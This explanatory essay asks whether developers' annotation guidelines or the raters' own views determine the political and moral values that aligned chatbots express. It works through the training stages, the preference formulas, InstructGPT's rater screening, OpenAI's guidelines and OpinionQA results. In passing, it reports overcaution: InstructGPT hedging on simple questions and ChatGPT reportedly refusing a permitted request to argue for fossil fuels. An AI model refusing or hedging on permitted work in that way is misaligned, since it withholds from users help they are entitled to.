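# Whether annotation guidelines or rater identity determines the values aligned models express

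## Where values can enter a language model during training

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models that have been trained further to act as assistants. Their answers to moral, political and cultural questions lean in recognisable directions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models often showed left-of-centre or libertarian leanings.

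Researchers disagree about where the values that aligned models express come from. Developers pay raters to write, score or compare answers for training, and give them written guidelines on how to judge. On one view, the guidelines determine nearly all of the model's values, so it matters little who the raters are. Other researchers think the raters' own opinions also shape the model. Some of the values may also come from the text and example answers the model learned from before any rater compared its replies.

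### One question, followed through the stages

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, use the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as their running example. Answering it requires a value judgment, unlike "What is the current immigration rate?", which can be answered with a number. In their illustration, a model's answer is neutral early in training and favourable to immigration at the end.

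The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, mostly from the web. The material on immigration, for example, comes from the people who wrote those web pages, and the developer decides which pages to keep. Political material makes up a small share of the corpus. Ceron and colleagues sampled about 474,000 English documents, excluding code and mathematics, from the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 3, a model with openly published training data. Their classifier labelled 3.84 percent of the documents left-leaning and 2.17 percent right-leaning, and found no evident leaning in the rest.

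Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would. A base model might likewise continue the immigration question as a newspaper column or a comment thread. At this stage, the model's "view" is a probability distribution over such continuations.

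Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers called demonstrations. If the demonstration for the immigration question lays out both sides and declines to choose, the model becomes more likely to do the same. People used to make that choice when they wrote the demonstrations, within the developer's instructions. The standard recipe around the launch of ChatGPT used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, mostly by human writers. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them from other models, including GPT-4o. Lambert judges that model-written text has largely replaced human-written text at this stage.

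A demonstration written today may therefore carry the leanings of an older chatbot, along with whatever shaped that chatbot. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave some models a leaning towards one group's opinions, then trained smaller models on the output. The smaller models picked up the leaning even though their training text contained no explicit opinion questions.

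After SFT, the developer collects preference data by asking raters to judge which of two or more answers is better. For the immigration question, a rater might compare a reply that lists arguments on both sides with one that argues for open borders, and mark a preference on a scale. Developers often reduce that mark to "better" or "worse" before training on it.

Raters have a real but narrow choice. The developer selects the questions, and the replies usually come from the model in training or a closely related one, because comparing a model's own outputs works best for improving it. In an ordinary comparison, a rater therefore cannot reward a restrictionist answer that the model never produces. The developer also sets the guidelines, often with a data vendor, and Lambert describes these as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. He lists as an open question whether paid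 raters "follow the instructions or their innate values". A model can also compare the replies, which is known as AI feedback, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their preference data comes from people.

The last step, preference optimization, makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a second model, called a reward model, that learns from the preference data to score any answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs. Recipes in 2026 use many more rounds of training and add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some also merge several specialist models into one at the end. Questions of value, such as whether immigration should stop, can't be checked automatically, so the stages described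 above are still the obvious places to look for where values enter.

### Two formulas and a worked example

Most of this machinery rests on an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it as follows. Every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

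$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The chance that one answer is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while an answer that scores 1 point higher is chosen about 73 percent of the time. To train a reward model, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

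The reward model turns the choices of the rater pool, the whole group of people whose judgments go into a dataset, into a number. Suppose 73 of 100 raters always pick answer Y, which favours immigration, and 27 always pick answer X, which favours restriction. The reward model learns an advantage of about 1 for Y. It would learn the same advantage if every rater picked Y 73 percent of the time, because it gives each answer a single score and so can't represent the difference between the two cases. If the pool divided evenly, neither answer would have an advantage. If the guidelines told everyone to pick Y and everyone complied, Y would be picked 100 percent of the time, and the raters' own opinions would have no effect on the data. Much of the dispute over guidelines and rater identity is about which of these situations is closest to real preference data.

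The scores also depend on the pretrained language model from which a reward model is usually built, which the raters do not shape. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that the reward model keeps some of the pretrained model's value biases. They describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

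The second formula concerns the model that comes out of preference optimization. Training pursues a high reward and pays a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to that trade-off:

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is the tuned model's probability of giving answer $y$. On the right side, $p_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's probability of giving the same answer, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The developer sets $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the tuned model closer to the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the model after SFT, while Christian and colleagues write an equivalent formula that starts from the base model. In a full pipeline, the starting probabilities already reflect both web text and demonstrations.

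In the simplest case, optimization starts directly from a base model, with $\beta = 1$. Suppose the base model gives X a probability of 0.8 and Y a probability of 0.2, and Y has a reward advantage of 1. The weight of X stays at 0.8, and the weight of Y becomes 0.2 × 2.718, or about 0.54. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.60 for X and 0.40 for Y. If the base model instead starts at 0.5 for each and the reward is the same, the weights are 0.5 and about 1.36, and the probabilities are about 0.27 for X and 0.73 for Y.

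So with the same raters and the same preferences, one model ends up mostly giving the restrictionist answer and the other mostly giving the favourable one. The reward multiplied the odds of Y by 2.718 in both models, so those odds still differ by a factor of four, as they did at the start. The raters would have to prefer Y by four to one just to bring the first model to an even split.

How much the starting point matters depends on $\beta$. If $\beta$ is halved to 0.5, the two models end up giving Y with probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.88. If it is much lower, both give Y almost every time. The developer's choice of $\beta$ therefore partly determines how far raters can override the starting point.

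Real training only approximates this solution, but experiments do show the influence of the starting point. Liu and colleagues took survey questions on which the majority answers of American Democrats and Republicans differ. They used SFT to produce eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, on data that ranged from no Democratic answers to only Democratic answers, and then trained each version further. DPO on an evenly mixed dataset left the versions close to where they had started, and the extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to balance. With a second round of SFT instead, every version crossed the midpoint when the share of Democratic answers in the new data was somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. The test used multiple-choice answers, so the results may not fully apply to free conversation, but they suggest that preference optimization, more than later training in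 general, keeps models near their starting point.

### What counts as an expressed value

In the worked example the model has a probability for each answer, and no single reply could reveal it. Replies also change with the wording of the question. For this reason researchers define a model's expressed values, the positions it takes on questions that call for a value judgment, over many prompts. Bhatia and colleagues write the value of a model $\theta$ on a topic $T$ as

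$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big], \qquad s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}$$

A model's stance on a topic can be expressed as the probability that its reply supports, stays neutral or opposes, averaged over prompts about the topic and the model's replies. On immigration, a model might score 0.5 for support, 0.4 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose (invented figures). To measure this, Bhatia and colleagues asked a model 50 questions on each of 11 topics, drew five replies to each question, and had GPT-4o classify the stances. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with the classification 92 percent of the time. Ceron and colleagues used more repetition, with 72 versions of every policy statement and 30 answers to each version.

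The definition covers only behaviour and doesn't imply that a model believes anything. It also usefully separates neutrality from opinion. A developer's rule against taking sides should increase the neutral share, whereas raters who reward answers they agree with should shift probability between "support" and "oppose". The separation is imperfect, because developers can also write guidelines that favour a side, and some raters sincerely prefer balance.

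### Who the raters are, and what they are for

"Rater identity" can mean membership of a demographic group, such as an age band or a level of education, or it can mean the individual rater, whose judgments others in the same group may not share.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared how well raters' demographics and individual identities predict their ratings. They gathered some 147,000 ratings by 2,614 American raters, who had judged texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment or safety, and trained a language model to predict each rating. Adding the rater's age, gender, race and education to the text improved the predictions a little. Adding an arbitrary number that identified the individual improved them far more, and demographics then contributed almost nothing further. For raters not included in the training data, demographics barely helped.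 The small gain from demographics alone came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, because their demographic description identified them as individuals.

In statistics, the ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's judgment from a group average. Orlikowski and colleagues apply the idea to raters in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). Consistent with this, an analysis of eight datasets cited in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) found that observable attributes, including political leaning, explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. However, Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge an earlier study in which demographics predicted ratings better than individual identifiers did.

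Groups may still matter for a question about immigration. Orlikowski's raters judged things like the politeness of emails, and the four attributes did not include party. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compared demographics with short descriptions of a rater's own values. The descriptions carried more predictive information in every dataset with demographic data except OpinionQA, which consists of American public-opinion surveys. Demographics may well predict people's political views better than their judgments of rudeness.

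Individual raters' quirks tend to cancel out in a large pool but can survive in a small one. A leaning that most raters share does not cancel out, however large the pool is and whether or not the leaning follows demographic lines. A developer who matches the pool to the census on age and gender may therefore not remove it.

Whether the rater pool *should* matter depends on what raters are there to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. In the first, which he calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every case. On a question about immigration, for example, the right choice is the one the designers would have made. The designers may recruit people likely to reproduce their judgments, test them against their own labels, drop those who diverge and overrule any rating they dislike. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's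 InstructGPT. Under this model, any influence of a rater's own politics is an error, and Coyne considers demands for a representative pool "simply misplaced".

Raters can also supply evidence about something other than the designers' wishes, and who belongs in the pool then depends on the kind of evidence needed. For factual questions, such as a medication dose, the developer needs raters with expertise. For judgments of harm, Coyne wants a wide range of people, because outsiders may miss harms that those affected can anticipate. A representative sample is the natural choice for measuring a community's own standards, such as whether it considers a phrase about migrants offensive. The developer should then keep the proportions of the votes, not just the majority verdict, because the ratings are meant to capture how opinion is divided.

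The role of authority gives raters the most power. Their choices bind the developer to some degree, solely because the raters are a randomly drawn, representative group, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature". One objection is that people whom a company hires and instructs cannot hold authority over it. Coyne replies that independent agencies supervise the governments that set them up, and that a company could keep a similar distance from its raters. He assigns political controversy to this role, including whether a chatbot should take a stance at all, so the immigration question presumably belongs here.

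A developer cannot select raters for agreement with its own views and also claim that they speak for the public. Coyne calls this combination "flatly inconsistent". Extension and evidence also usually conflict, except where the designers themselves aim to follow the community's standard or an objective one.

Coyne's roles describe what a developer has reason to want from raters, but the raters' recorded choices may reflect something else. A company can intend only extension, write guidelines that don't cover immigration, and get a 73 to 27 split in the choices that reflects its raters' politics. Another company can recruit a perfectly representative sample of the public and then give them guidelines so detailed that any other group would have produced the same data.

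## The case that developers' guidelines decide

People who think developers' guidelines decide a model's values argue that raters have little room to act on their own opinions about issues such as immigration or abortion, because the developer writes the rules, picks people who can apply them, and rewrites the rules when the ratings come out wrong.

The best-documented example is OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Developers have since changed much of the training method, but the paper gives an unusually detailed account of how a company hired, instructed and checked its raters.

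### How OpenAI chose and instructed InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They wrote demonstrations for SFT and ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts for the reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues say that their model reflects their own preferences, among others: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They wrote the instructions that raters used when writing demonstrations and choosing between answers, and they settled edge cases in a shared chat room. But they also name the raters, who produced the data, and the customers who supplied most of the prompts. They therefore don't go as far as saying that developers' guidelines alone decide the model's values,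 though their hiring process comes closer to supporting that view.

Candidates first took a test. The researchers had flagged a set of prompts and answers for sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political and judgmental material. They measured how often each candidate agreed with them on these flags and on rankings of answers by overall quality. They also scored candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7, and asked for which topics or cultural groups candidates felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers then chose subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on flags and rankings and a score of 6 for the written replies.

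The raters who passed worked under long instructions. The version for the final evaluations defines helpful, truthful and harmless answers and explains how to trade these qualities off. In most cases the more truthful and harmless answer should win. A much more helpful answer can win instead, but only if it is just slightly less truthful or harmless and the task is not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice or loan applications. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear."

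While collecting the training data, however, OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first. A rater who cared most about preventing harm was supposed to set that concern aside when labeling the training data and then act on it in the evaluations. OpenAI thus treated the raters as people applying a policy, and expected their ratings to change when its instructions did.

Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that one of their instructions contributed to InstructGPT's excessive hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers had told raters to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty, and they think this led the reward model to score hedged answers higher in general. They did not test this. If they are right, the same instruction would make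 a model more likely to answer questions about immigration with "there are many views", whatever the raters thought about immigration.

### Would other raters have produced the same model?

The identity of the raters matters only if different raters would have made different choices. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by hiring a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, and keeping its ratings out of the training data. The new raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the underlying base model, about as often as the original raters did, so OpenAI had not simply fitted the model to the tastes of the 40 original raters. But the comparison is coarse, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, and both progressive and conservative raters would notice that.

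In a finer test, the researchers split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and had the models predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6 percent of the time for raters they had not been trained on and 72.4 percent for raters they had. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so about seven-eighths of the models' advantage over guessing carried over to new raters.

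Reward models trained on four of the groups were only 2.8 points less accurate on the fifth. The drop would have been much larger if each group had strong tastes of its own. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to the whole pool, and OpenAI could probably have replaced a fifth of its raters with similar people without much changing the average score of an answer.

But the average covers every kind of prompt, from brainstorming to summaries, and few prompts called for a value judgment. In the reward model's training set, 1.1 percent of prompts asked for a moral judgment and 7.7 percent for opinionated content. If the reward models got every moral question wrong for the unseen raters, their overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.8 points. The drop that the researchers observed could therefore include a complete split between groups on moral questions. The test is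 good evidence that raters share a sense of what makes an answer useful, but weak evidence about their politics.

The raters also disagreed fairly often. Any two of them made the same choice 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent in the unscreened group. Defenders of the guidelines view can plausibly argue that much of this disagreement may have come from close calls rather than clashing values, since researchers on an earlier text summarisation project agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time. Still, to save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons, so most choices entered the data without a majority vote to correct them.

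### OpenAI's rules for political topics

By early 2023, right-wing commentators were accusing ChatGPT of liberal bias. OpenAI responded with a blog post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), and released the part of its guidelines that dealt with political and controversial topics. The post is probably the clearest public statement of the guidelines view. It describes "reviewers" who rate possible outputs using the company's guidelines. Some guidance was specific ("do not complete requests for illegal content") and some was broad ("avoid taking a position on controversial topics"). OpenAI could not write a rule for every input, so it relied on the model to generalise from the rated examples. It also met with reviewers weekly to answer questions and clarify the guidance.

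OpenAI's guidelines prohibited reviewers from favouring any political group, and the company called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". On this view, the guidelines define the values the model is supposed to have, and a political lean is an error in carrying out the guidelines. But OpenAI conceded that reviewers were "an additional source of potential bias", and was working on sharing aggregate demographic information about them for that reason.

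According to Kopytoff's *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023), the guidelines date from July 2022, and OpenAI updated them that December, shortly after ChatGPT's release. A section on "culture war" topics names abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. Its main rules appear in The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules for answering*. On a controversial topic, the chatbot should offer to describe the viewpoints of some people and movements, and where possible break a loaded question into simpler informational ones. It should not take a side or judge one group good or bad. If a user asks for an argument for something, it should generally write one, unless the request is inflammatory or dangerous. OpenAI defined that exception narrowly, as promoting ideas, actions or crimes that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide or slavery.

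These rules largely determine how a rater should judge replies to the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A rater who follows them would mark down a reply that argues for either open or closed borders. The rater would prefer one that sets out what each side believes or turns to questions with factual answers, such as how many people arrive each year. If the user instead asked for an essay in favour of stopping immigration, the rater should presumably reward a model that simply wrote it. Neither judgment depends on the rater's own views on immigration.

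But if guidelines decide the values a model expresses, a rule against taking sides makes the left-of-centre leanings that researchers have measured in many models harder to explain.

One possible answer is that the political lean comes from other rules that don't appear political. The InstructGPT evaluation instructions counted damage to the environment as a harm. A rater who applied that literally could mark down an essay in favour of fossil fuels without having any view on energy policy. The Verge lists a refusal to write arguments for using more fossil fuels among the complaints against ChatGPT, although OpenAI's guidelines gave that request as an example of one the chatbot should fulfil "without qualifiers". OpenAI may have added the example after the complaints, or the training may not have had the intended effect. No public evidence links the refusals to the wording about the environment,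 so this example only shows how rules that nobody meant as political could produce a lean. If the lean did not arise that way, it came from somewhere other than the guidelines.

### The Model Spec

Since May 2024 OpenAI has published a much broader document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It began partly as a successor to the reviewer guidelines. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it intended the document as guidelines for the researchers and "AI trainers" who work on RLHF, and that it would also explore how far models could learn from the text directly. The more they learn this way, as models trained on a constitution do, the less training depends on human judgments through which a rater's opinions could enter.

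The first version made an objective point of view the default, told the model to "inform, not influence", and included the rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In OpenAI's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the model has given the scientific consensus. The ideal reply is to say that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and not argue further. OpenAI labelled a reply that keeps contradicting the user as non-ideal. Plenty of conscientious people would rank those two replies the other way round, so if the guidelines view is right, the rule has to override a rater's first instinct.

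In later versions, OpenAI sorted the instructions by how easily other people can override them. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in conversation, but a hint from the context can override a guideline-level instruction. Objectivity is a user-level instruction. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user can ask for a different point of view but has to do so explicitly, so that the model's stance does not drift with the tone of the conversation. The company also promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never deliberately use system messages (instructions it adds to a conversation) to compromise objectivity.

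The most recent revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, dated August 18, 2026, clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which political questions often contain. None of the changes OpenAI names there concerns political neutrality itself.

OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, for several reasons. The company usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, so training can lag behind it. Training can also accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. Alongside the post, the company released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible. It believes the results show real and broad improvement over time, though a small part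 of the gain comes from judging older models by newer policies.

The admissions are more useful than the improvement for working out where a model's values come from. Behaviour that training teaches by accident could come from the raters, the demonstrations or the pretraining text. Better compliance would not prove that the written rules caused the behaviour. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes what the company wants and leaves open how to get it. A model could be neutral on immigration because raters applied a rule about neutrality, or because the demonstrations were already neutral.

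If guidelines decide which values models express, the natural way for the public to have a say is to help draft them rather than to join the rater pool. OpenAI tried this on a modest scale for *Collective alignment* (2025), surveying more than 1,000 people worldwide. It found that they largely agreed with the Spec and adopted some changes where they did not. In Coyne's terms, this approach would shift any authority from raters to the people the developer consults about the rules, although OpenAI still decided which changes to make.

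### Experiments on instructions

OpenAI's documents mostly show what the company intended. Researchers can test whether instructions displace raters' opinions, and the cleanest test comes from work on hate speech. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting judgments. In descriptive annotation, the people who commission the data want raters' own beliefs, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they want raters to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A social media company that needs posts labelled under its content policy wants the prescriptive kind, and so does a chatbot developer that treats raters as stand-ins for its own staff.

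The researchers randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question to the raters | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Use your own judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
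| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. If $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters here. Working back from the figures in the table, chance alone would have given the personal-judgment group about 67 percent agreement, so its 73.9 percent is not much of an achievement. With detailed guidelines, chance would have given about 71 percent, and the raters reached almost 94.

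Raters were assigned to groups at random, so the guidelines are the only good explanation for a gap this large. The gap is the best evidence for the view, since the raters were ordinary people who disagreed about what is hateful, and written rules removed most of that disagreement. The short definition made no difference, and the posts that divided the raters who received it did not differ systematically from those that divided the personal-judgment group. This suggests that they, too, relied on their own views.

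Much therefore depends on which of these groups a chatbot's raters resemble. If chance agreement on a choice between two answers is 50 percent, the 72.6 percent agreement among InstructGPT's raters corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, which falls between the groups with and without detailed guidelines. This rough comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks are so different. A team can write a thorough rulebook for a single question such as "Is this post hate speech?" OpenAI's raters had to compare stories, summaries and advice on almost any subject, and OpenAI ended its instructions for the hardest trade-offs by telling them to use their best judgment.

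Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines can't remove all subjectivity, because some cases will always fall into gaps and implicit biases may persist even where the guidance is explicit. They recommend a diverse group of raters even for prescriptive work, which suggests that they think rater identity still makes a difference.

Instructions can also shape data in ways their writers never intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the test questions after reading instructions that contained about eight examples on average. For each dataset, the researchers identified the dominant pattern in those examples, meaning the most frequent short phrase and its close variants. The pattern appeared in an average of 72.7 percent of the instruction examples, and in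 60.5 percent of the questions workers wrote.

Workers sometimes copied the examples in their instructions closely. In the part of one dataset that asks how long events last, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 87.6 percent of the questions that workers wrote, although "for how much time" or "what is the duration of" would have worked equally well. In another dataset, 36 percent of the examples asked for someone's or something's name, as did nearly 60 percent of the workers' questions. These phrasings might simply be the natural way to ask such questions, so Parmar and colleagues took two of the datasets and compared questions from workers who had seen examples with questions from workers who had not. The dominant pattern was much less frequent without the examples.

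Because this evidence concerns the wording people use when they write text, it bears more closely on demonstrations than on choices between two answers. If the guidelines for an SFT dataset contained one sample reply on abortion that opened by listing both sides, many of the demonstrations on immigration would probably open that way too. But the result does not fit well with the idea that a developer's *policy* decides, because the workers copied features of the instructions that nobody had chosen as policy, and whoever wrote the instructions may not have known they were there.

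### Screening makes raters and guidelines hard to separate

The main weakness of the case for guidelines is that OpenAI's hiring test favored people who already agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. When these raters later produce the ratings the company wants, they may be following its instructions or rating as they would have anyway.

Two developers who want balanced answers on immigration could get them in different ways. One could hire whoever applies and write rules so effective that every rater picks the balanced answer. The other could hire only people who already prefer balance and give them rules they hardly need. The two datasets would be identical, with the same high agreement between raters. Splitting the raters into five groups would not distinguish the developers, because every group at the second company would have been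 selected for the same preference. If both companies dropped their rules, only the first dataset would change.

InstructGPT's unscreened raters give this case some support. They agreed with one another at least as often as the screened raters did, so the screening test can't have been the only source of agreement. But they came from the same vendors, and their general preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is weak evidence of how they would have judged a political answer.

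The filter could also have unintentionally skewed the mix of contractors. OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. But Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to rate social media comments as toxic. If OpenAI's researchers flagged content readily, a test of agreement with them would have favoured candidates who did the same, and some groups would have passed more often than others.

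A defender can reply that the screening test was also the developer's decision, so the developer's values prevail either way. This is a fair defense of the claim that the developer decides, but not of the claim that the raters' identity matters little, because the developer would be getting its way partly by choosing them. Some of the test presumably measured only careful reading, but since it included political and judgmental material, it probably measured outlook as well. Comparing ratings from candidates who failed with ratings from those who passed, under the same instructions, would help show how much the choice of raters contributed.

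## The case that raters' own views decide

OpenAI told its raters not to favour any political group, yet many chatbots lean left of centre. People who think raters' own views determine a model's values explain this by saying that most of the raters leaned that way themselves.

On this account, raters' views can shape a model's values even when the raters follow the guidelines. A rater who thinks immigration benefits a country will tend to find a reply that agrees with her clearer and better informed, and may mark it as better without noticing that she has made a political choice. Guidelines for an assistant that answers questions on every subject can't anticipate most such cases. If most raters share her leaning, the reward model learns it as part of what makes an answer good, and it then affects the scores of replies to questions no rater saw.

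If raters' own views decide a model's values, tuning on human feedback should move the model away from the opinions in its pretraining text and towards those of the people who gave the feedback. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues reported roughly this shift in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They tested models from 2022 or earlier, so their numbers are out of date, but the study is still the main evidence for the rater view.

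### OpinionQA and its alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. The dataset has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to family life, including 19 on immigration. Pew also recorded its respondents' backgrounds, so the researchers could work out how 60 groups had answered, such as Democrats, Mormons and people aged 65 or over.

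The researchers put the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each question had lettered options, and they recorded the probability that the model's next piece of text would be "A", "B" and so on. They set aside the "Refused" option and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to one. They could then compare each model's spread of answers with that of any group.

Their alignment score for two such spreads, $D_1$ and $D_2$, over a set of questions $Q$ is

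$$A(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{WD(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1} \right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of answer options and $WD$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of options that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, and the score runs from 0 to 1. The measure accounts for the order of the options, so if everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" gets a better score than one that always answers "not at all".

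One of the Pew questions asks how much the growing number of illegal immigrants working in the country contributes to economic inequality. Suppose two groups and a model answer as follows (the percentages are invented).

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Group B | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Model | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

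The distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. For Group A, the totals after each of the first three options are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and for the model they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The gaps add up to 1.0, so the score is 1 − 1.0/3, or about 0.67. For Group B, the only gap is 0.1 and the score is about 0.97, so the model is much closer to Group B on this question.

The score also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that always picked "not too much", the most common answer in Group B, would score 0.77 against that group, because it never gives the answers the other 60 percent chose. A model that picked at random would score 0.87. A low score can therefore mean that a model's opinions differ from the group's or that it expresses only the group's most common opinion, and a model with hardly any opinions can score well.

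### What changed in OpenAI's models

None of the models matched the American public closely. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was, and most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

The base models from both companies were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberals, people with high incomes, and the well educated. They were also closest to Americans with no religion or one other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. Santurkar and colleagues wrote that these groups "line up with the demographics" of the raters OpenAI described in its InstructGPT paper.

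The newest model tested, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, and it put about that much on approval of Joe Biden. Its answers were closest to the most common ones among liberals and moderates but lacked the variety found within those groups, a result the researchers called almost a caricature.

Raters don't need to hold extreme views to produce answers this extreme. If 60 percent of raters prefer an answer, the reward model gives it an advantage of about 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, preference optimization multiplies the odds of that answer by nearly 60, so a model that started out evenly divided gives it 98 percent of the time. A modest liberal majority among the raters could thus have produced a model that almost never gives a conservative answer. But a guideline that led raters to choose the liberal answer 60 percent of the time would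 have had the same effect.

AI21's tuned model is an exception because it stayed close to the base models, so tuning on human feedback evidently doesn't always make a model more liberal. This is consistent with the rater view, since companies with different raters should end up with different models. But AI21's raters are unknown, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that the version they treated as a base model may already have had some training on instructions. If so, the comparison would miss part of tuning's effect.

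The starting point of the shift is uncertain too. A base model that spreads its answers fairly evenly will most closely match groups whose opinions are divided, whether or not it has learned their views from the web. Moderates are presumably more divided than committed liberals, so some of the apparent shift from moderate to liberal opinions may only reflect the model's answers becoming less evenly spread.

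### Who InstructGPT's raters were

OpenAI sent its InstructGPT raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of the roughly 40 replied. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education. They match the OpinionQA findings less well than the remark about demographics suggests.

| | Americans closest to OpenAI's tuned models | Raters who answered OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|
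| Education | Well educated | 89% had a university degree |
| Politics | Liberal | No figures |
| Income | High | No figures |
| Religion | None, or outside Buddhism, Islam and Hinduism | No figures |
| Nationality | Not applicable (US survey) | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, the rest from seven other countries |

The clearest match is on education. Santurkar and colleagues also mention that the raters were mostly young and either Southeast Asian or white. The politically interesting part of their finding is the models' liberal opinions, but OpenAI published nothing about its raters' politics.

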